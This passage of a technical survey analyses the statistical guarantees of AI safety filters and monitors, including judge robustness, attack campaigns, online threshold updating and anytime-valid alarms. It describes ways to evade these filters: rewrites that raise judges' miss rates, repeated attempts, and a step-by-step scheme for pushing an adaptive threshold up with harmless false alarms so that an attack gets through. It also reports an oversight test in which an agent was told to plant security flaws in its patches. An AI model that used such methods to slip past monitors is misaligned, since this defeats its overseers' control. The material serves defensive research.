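Measured values of η are far too large for this correction to work. Ray applied one fixed rewrite, chosen in advance, to 35 violating instructions and scored them with 11 judges at a threshold of 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these increases. With a rise of 20 points, the tightened target doesn't exist for any δ′ of 20% or less, even in an episode with a single call. The true η could be higher, since Ray tested only one rewrite at one threshold. Testing more attacks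 can't provide the proven upper limit on η that the correction needs, because attacks only establish a lower limit.

Ray also shows that if attacks lower the judge's scores for violations to the level of ordinary calls, a gate that misses no violations has to block almost every harmless call.

### Whether a robust filter can be learned

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, ask how many examples it takes to train a classifier that withstands a known set of changes. They count an example as an error if any allowed change makes the classifier get it wrong. Their theorem covers every family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension v and every set of allowed changes. If some classifier in the family makes no such errors, a learner can get the error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ using

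O((v·v*/ε) · log(v·v*/ε) + (1/ε) · log(1/δ))

examples. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which measures how richly the classifiers' verdicts vary from one input to another. It can be almost as large as 2^(v+1), so the sample may have to grow exponentially with v. For linear classifiers, v* is only proportional to v. A linear probe with 4,000 weights would still have a v·v* in the region of 16 million, before dividing by ε. If every classifier in the family makes some errors, the cost grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

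The learner may have to return a classifier from outside the family. Montasser and colleagues construct a family with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which every method that must choose a member fails. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which some member makes no errors, but the member the method chooses has an error rate above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The members agree on the original examples and differ only on altered versions, each at its own hidden points, so a sample of originals gives too little information to choose between them.

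One method trains many classifiers from the family on small subsets of the examples and combines them by majority vote. The combined classifier is right on every allowed version of every training example. Because it can be reconstructed from a small number of those examples, it can't have overfitted badly. The method assumes the learner can find classifiers that handle every allowed change to their training examples, which is the same computing problem as before.

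An operator who sets one threshold on a frozen score avoids these difficulties. Each harmful example's worst-case loss is still a single step in t, so the pseudo-dimension is still 1 and the operator doesn't need a rule from outside the family. With two thresholds on separate scores, the bound on the pseudo-dimension grows slowly with k, the number of possible versions of each example. Counting cells gives a bound of 5 when k is 1, 29 when k is 1,000 and 51 when k is a million. Montasser and colleagues find a similar, roughly logarithmic dependence on k for learning in general.

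All of this assumes that some available classifier can separate attacks from harmless requests. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this assumption can fail when the filter runs much faster than the language model it protects. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model has a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic tools that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

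More calibration data can't help if the filter can't distinguish attacks from harmless inputs. It then flags both at almost the same rate, so a filter with a 0.1% false-alarm rate misses about 99.9% of the attacks.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on outputs, including some that run for longer than the model. Their result applies when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, as it may be with a complicated business plan.

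These are proofs that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way. The prompt result also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model and to work without access to the model's internals. It rules out a general proof that a small external filter, trained on enough examples, can protect any model, but it doesn't apply to a probe that reads the guarded model's activations or to a second-stage classifier about as large as the model.

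### Repeated attempts and whole campaigns

Even a filter with a low miss rate can fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
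| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the miss rate per attempt has to be about 0.05%. Certifying that rate with a 5% failure probability takes at least 5,990 harmful examples.

Real attempts aren't independent, so as with the steps of an episode, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance, could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. People also learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. If the filter adds random noise, resending the same request gives it another chance to get through.

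For these reasons, the whole campaign is the best unit for a claim about attackers, meaning everything one attacker tries until they succeed, give up or lose access. One success may be all the attacker needs, so the share of campaigns that succeed is a closer measure of harm than the share of messages that get through. As with whole episodes, messages within a campaign can depend on each other without invalidating the guarantee. Measuring whole campaigns also takes into account other defences, such as account bans, that end a campaign early. The red-team results for Constitutional Classifiers++, by contrast, are rates per million queries, which don't give one determined attacker's chance of success.

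An operator can't set t from recordings of old campaigns, for the same reason that ungated logs can't calibrate a gate that lets an agent continue after a block. They have to freeze the whole filter first and then run new campaigns against it. If none of n independent campaigns succeeds, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Campaigns, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate |
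|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of 30 campaigns succeeds, the limit rises to about 15%. At 40 hours each, 300 campaigns would take 12,000 hours of work, so few operators could show a success rate below 1% this way.

The limit applies only to attackers like the testers. Someone with more time, more accounts or better knowledge of the filter may get past it more often, so the operator should report how long the testers had, how many attempts they could make and what they knew. Hiring testers at random from a defined pool, as Conf-Guard suggests, at least makes clear which attackers the result covers.

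Campaigns also stop being independent when attackers share successful methods. If someone publishes one, later attackers can start with it, and the success rate may jump even though the filter hasn't changed. The operator then has to fix the weakness, freeze the new version and run fresh campaigns with testers who know the published method.

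## Updating the threshold while the system runs

Recalibration leaves t fixed until someone has collected and labelled a new sample. An operator could instead adjust t after every labelled exchange, so that the filter follows changes in traffic as they happen. Guarantees for this kind of updating don't assume a fixed distribution, so there is no true error rate for them to bound. Many of them limit regret instead, which compares the operator's mistakes with those of the best fixed threshold on the same T exchanges:

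regret = Σ loss(tᵢ, exchange i) − min over t of Σ loss(t, exchange i).

Here tᵢ is the threshold in use for exchange i, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows the best fixed threshold until after the last exchange. If regret grows more slowly than T, the operator's average loss approaches that of the best fixed threshold.

### An opponent who halves the interval

In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to T. An opponent who knows how the operator sets t can cause this by putting each new score in the middle of the range of thresholds that have made no mistakes so far, then picking whichever label makes the filter wrong.

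| Score | Operator's t | Filter's decision | True label | Thresholds with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | pass | harmful | below 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | flag | harmless | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.30 | flag | harmless | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | pass | harmful | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

The filter has been wrong four times out of four, while a fixed threshold of 0.40 would have been right every time. If this continues for 1,000 exchanges, the filter will make 1,000 mistakes, while some fixed threshold would have made none. Choosing t at random only halves the number of mistakes, because the opponent can pick labels by flipping a coin and still cause 500 on average. If the examples are instead sampled at random, 738 are enough to estimate one error rate to within 5 percentage points at every threshold.

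The Littlestone dimension measures how long such a game can last. It is defined using trees of scores in which each label leads to a different next score. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which, for every path, some rule in the family agrees with all the labels. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) gives the formal definition. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the halving can continue forever (*Online Learning*, 2011). *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) explains that no method can learn a family with infinite Littlestone dimension online, even when some rule in the family makes no mistakes. If the dimension is a finite number L, the best possible regret is of order √(LT).

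The halving stops on a computer because scores have limited precision. If a filter stores scores to seven decimal places, the opponent can halve the range about 23 times. A standard method that chooses randomly among the ten million thresholds then has an expected regret of at most about 2,800 over a million exchanges, if the opponent can't predict its choices.

### Dispersion

Balcan, Dick and Vitercik (2017), in *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization*, give a condition that allows low regret without limiting precision. They call a set of loss functions (w, k)-dispersed if every ball of radius w in the parameter space contains jumps from at most k of them. With a single threshold, each exchange's loss jumps at its score, so the condition requires that no interval of length 2w contain more than k scores. The halving sequence is far from meeting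 this condition, because every score after the tenth falls in an interval less than 0.001 wide.

Their method, the exponentially weighted forecaster, draws each threshold at random with a probability density proportional to

exp(−λ × mistakes that threshold would have made so far).

The operator can calculate this because one labelled exchange shows how every threshold would have done. With d parameters in a region of radius R, losses of at most H, and slopes of at most S between jumps, the expected regret is at most of order

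H · (√(T · d · log(R/w)) + k) + T · S · w.

For a single threshold with losses of 0 or 1, this is √(T · log(R/w)) + k. Every threshold within w of the best one makes at most k more mistakes, so good thresholds make up about w/R of the range. Finding one of them is like choosing among R/w options, so R/w enters the formula only through its logarithm.

If the scores are independent and no score's probability density exceeds κ, an interval of width w contains on average at most κwT of the T scores. Setting w to 1/(κ√T) makes this bound √T. Chance adds another term of order √T, up to logarithms, so the total regret is of the same order. For a million exchanges and a κ of 10, working through the proof gives a regret of roughly 3,300, or 0.33 percentage points.

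That bound is too loose for a filter against rare misuse. If 100 of the million exchanges are harmful, a filter that never flags anything makes only 100 mistakes, so the bound allows a filter that is much worse than none. Counting each miss as 1,000 mistakes doesn't help, because H rises to 1,000 and the bound rises with it.

Adding random noise to the scores limits their density, whatever an attacker writes. With uniform noise over a range 0.02 wide, the density is at most 50, and the halving attack stops working after about six exchanges because the attacker can no longer aim precisely enough. But the noise also makes the scores less precise and helps anyone who resends a refused request.

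Coarse scores produce many ties, which have the opposite effect. The theorem can still hold, because it needs dispersion only around the best threshold. For example, if a judge's scores are 0.1 apart, the best threshold can fall between two scores, with no jumps nearby. Ties cause more trouble for the simpler updating rule described below.

### Smoothed opponents and several parameters

A smoothed adversary doesn't choose each input directly, but chooses a distribution to draw it from, whose density can be at most 1/σ times that of some base distribution. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gives a regret of order √(vT · ln(T/σ)) against an adversary that fixes these distributions in advance, where v is the VC dimension. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves nearly the same bound for adversaries that react to the learner. A little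 randomness in the inputs therefore makes the regret depend on the VC dimension, which is 1 for a single threshold, instead of the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite.

When traffic changes, even the best fixed threshold may perform poorly. Balcan, Dick and Sharma (2019), in *Learning piecewise Lipschitz functions in changing environments*, compare the learner with a sequence of settings that can change s times. For typical dispersed losses, their regret bound is of order √(sdT · log T) + s√T, which grows with the number of changes allowed.

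Tuning weights can concentrate the jumps in the loss even when the scores are well spread. Suppose a filter flags an exchange when ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ exceeds 0.5, and s₂ always equals 1 − s₁. Every exchange's loss then jumps at w = 0.5, even if each score is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In *Online Optimization of Piecewise-Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data-Driven Algorithm Design* (2026), Balcan, Pegden and Sharma pose open questions about when losses with complicated boundaries still allow low regret.

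In August, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered two of them for a single tuned parameter in *Sharp Root Anti-Concentration via Projective Incidence and Ordered Root Laws*. When the jumps are the roots of a random polynomial, the chance that one falls in a short interval is at most proportional to the interval's length if and only if the lowest root, the second-lowest and so on each have a bounded density. This holds even if the polynomial's coefficients depend on one another. They used their results to prove regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for two methods that classify data by similarity. A filter's operator would still have to show that the filter's jumps meet the bounded-density condition.

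### Moving t after every mistake

A simpler rule aims to keep one error rate at a target. After each harmless exchange, the operator sets

tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ + η(eᵢ − α),

where eᵢ is 1 if the filter flagged the exchange and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. A false alarm raises t by η(1 − α), and a correct pass lowers it by ηα. To control misses, the operator updates after harmful exchanges and reverses the signs. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this idea in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. Their version adjusts the level at which it takes a quantile of past scores, whereas this one adjusts t directly.

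In a short run with a 20% target and a step size of 0.10, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.08 and each pass lowers it by 0.02.

| Harmless score | t | Decision | Next t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 | pass | 0.58 |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | flag | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | pass | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | pass | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | pass | 0.60 |

The filter flagged one exchange in five, exactly the target, and t is back where it started. The two facts are connected. Adding up the updates over T harmless exchanges gives

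t_final − t_start = η × (false alarms − αT),

and dividing by ηT gives

false-alarm rate − α = (t_final − t_start)/(ηT).

If scores run from 0 to 1, t can't go far. Above 1 the filter flags nothing, so t falls, and below 0 it flags everything, so t rises. As long as t starts between 0 and 1, it never ends up more than 1 + η from its starting point, and

|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT).

This guarantee holds for every possible sequence of scores. With a step size of 0.01, the measured rate is certain to be within 0.1 percentage points of the target after 101,000 harmless exchanges.

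Like the earlier caps on false alarms, this bound doesn't limit misses.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the miss rate in any particular hour. Suppose an operator uses a 5% target for misses and a step size of 0.001, and the threshold t is 0.70 when attackers find a method that scores 0.50. About 210 attacks in a row get through before t falls far enough to catch them. A larger step size makes t adjust faster but also swing more.

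The rule also pushes the error rate up to the target even when a lower rate is possible. If a classifier separated attacks from harmless requests perfectly, a fixed threshold could avoid every mistake, but the rule would keep raising t after each caught attack until some attacks got through. The operator can prevent this by setting a maximum for t, and the upper limit on misses still holds.

When many scores are tied, the rule can meet its target by alternating between a threshold that flags too many emails and one that flags too few. Suppose 3% of harmless emails score exactly 0.8, another 0.1% score higher, and the target is to flag 1% of harmless emails. No fixed threshold gives a rate between 0.1% and 3.1%, so t moves back and forth across 0.8. The filter flags 3.1% of harmless emails about 30% of the time and 0.1% the rest of the time, so whether an email scoring 0.8 gets through depends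 on when it arrives.

Updating the threshold can also hide a failure. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested updating on a system that answers questions with a list of up to ten options, with a target of leaving out the right answer 10% of the time. After a harmful change in the questions, the system left out the right answer 10.7% of the time with an updated threshold and 48.6% with a fixed one. But with the updated threshold, its lists contained 8.9 of the ten options on average, so they ruled out very little. A safety filter could similarly keep its miss rate on target by flagging nearly everything.

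### Overseeing agents and robots

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same update to decisions. In May 2026, Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, used it to let weaker models supervise a stronger agent. Each overseer scores every action the agent proposes, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

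usefulness − λ × penalty.

After each decision, λ changes by η(loss − α), so a harmful action makes the system more cautious. If the default action is always harmless and the system always chooses it when λ is large enough, the average loss after n decisions is at most α plus a term proportional to 1/n.

The test used 300 software tasks. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each task, and half the time it was told to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. Always using the most minimal patch, which was the safe default, solved 12.0% of tasks. Always using the most thorough patch solved 29.0% but deployed a planted flaw in 55.0% of tasks.

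The last column below shows how much a random choice between those two patches would solve on average, with the same share of planted flaws and no overseers.

| Target | Planted flaws deployed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

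The system tracked its targets closely but solved only about one to four more tasks out of 300 than random choice would have. So the experiment is good evidence that the update controls the rate of planted flaws, but weak evidence that the overseers could recognise them. A second test, with text-based games, gave more useful results. At a 15% target in one game, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate.

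Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai applied adaptive updating to robots in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (April 2026). Their filter switches to a backup policy when a learned estimate of safety, minus a margin for error, is too low. The margin grows after the estimate proves too optimistic and shrinks otherwise. In simulations of a car and another robot, the filter led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. They call the guarantee "soft" because it limits how often the estimates are wrong over time, measured using the learned model itself, and doesn't prove the backup policy is safe.

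### When the feedback is missing, late or hostile

A text filter usually can't check its last prediction one step later, the way a robot can. If it refuses a request before the chatbot answers, nobody can see whether the answer would have been harmful, and if it lets an exchange through, probably nobody will read it.

Learning theorists call this kind of one-sided feedback apple tasting, because a learner has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines it as feedback in which the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a filter whose reviewers read only flagged exchanges, predicting 1 means flagging the exchange.

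This breaks the rule for controlling misses, because nobody reads the exchanges that the filter misses. Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.1 and the threshold t starts at 0.60. Each attack the filter catches raises t by 0.005, and no miss lowers it. After 80 caught attacks, t reaches 1 and the filter no longer flags anything.

The remedy is to label some exchanges at random, whatever their scores. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that must either make a decision and never learn whether it was right, or send the case to an expert. Their method asks the expert with a fixed probability ε. It multiplies the loss on each of these cases by 1/ε to account for the unlabelled cases, then favours thresholds with lower total loss. Setting ε to T^(−1/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3), which they show is the best possible rate.

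They tested the method on prompts labelled as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. The classifier had been trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. The method returned a list of possible labels for each prompt and requested the true label about 5% of the time. With 64 possible thresholds, its lists contained the right label for 72% of the adversarial prompts and had about three entries on average. The proven minimum for that share was only about 48%.

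When harm is rare, random labelling takes as much work here as it does when collecting a calibration sample. The proof also assumes that the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who react to the filter.

When labels arrive late, the guarantee takes longer to tighten. Overman and Bayati show that if every label arrives within D rounds, the bound on the average loss after n decisions rises by about D/n. If a service gets 100 attacks a day and user reports take a week to arrive, D is 700 attacks. The delay still adds about one percentage point to the bound after 70,000 attacks, or nearly two years. The guarantee doesn't cover misses that nobody reports.

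An attacker can also manipulate the update rule. Suppose the rule controls false alarms with a 0.1% target and a step size of 0.01, and the threshold t is 0.70. The attacker sends about 20 harmless questions worded to score above 0.90. Each one is a false alarm and raises t by about 0.01, so t reaches 0.90 and an attack that scores 0.85 gets through. Bringing t back down takes about 20,000 correct passes, or roughly half an hour at a million exchanges a day. The attacker can then start again. The false-alarm guarantee holds throughout. To limit this, the operator can update only on a random sample with at most one exchange per user, and keep t within a range fixed in advance.

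### Alarms that stay valid however often one looks

An operator who moves t automatically still needs to know when something has gone wrong. Running an ordinary test every day doesn't work for long, because each day adds another chance of a false warning, just as each step of an episode does. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the same fault in an earlier version of Leong's monitor for safety classifiers, because that version covered each window of recent scores separately.

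An anytime-valid alarm has one limit on false warnings that covers the whole run, however long it lasts. It works like a series of bets against the claim that all is well. Start a running number M at 1, and after each harmless exchange multiply it by

1 + λ(eᵢ − α),

where λ is between 0 and 1/α and is fixed before the exchange arrives. If the false-alarm rate is at most α, this factor averages at most 1, so M doesn't grow on average. The operator raises the alarm when M reaches 1/δ. Suppose that happens with probability P while nothing is wrong. Someone who stopped at that moment would have an M of at least 1/δ with probability P, so M would average at least P/δ. Since the average can't exceed 1, P is at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. The monthly check in the section on changed traffic is such a bet, with λ at about 2.

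The guarantee depends on knowing what normal data looks like. Leong also tried a betting test on classifier scores, but estimated the normal average from 500 scores, so the exact guarantee didn't apply. The guarantee also covers only one run of the test. If an operator starts a new test for each of 10,000 agent tasks with δ at 5%, they can expect up to 500 false warnings.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robots whose safety proof relies on a learned function. An alarm means the robot's movements no longer fit a condition of the proof, not that an accident is about to happen. On a robot controlled by a vision and language model, unsafe runs became less common when the alarm was set to trigger a preset intervention. The checks took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

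An alarm on the current false-alarm rate is nearly useless when the filter's threshold is being updated, because the updates keep that rate near its target. The operator should instead test the original threshold by recording whether each harmless exchange in a random sample would have exceeded it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* ran a fixed threshold and an updated one on the same scores. The alarm on the fixed threshold went off after a harmful change, while the updated threshold's error rate barely moved.
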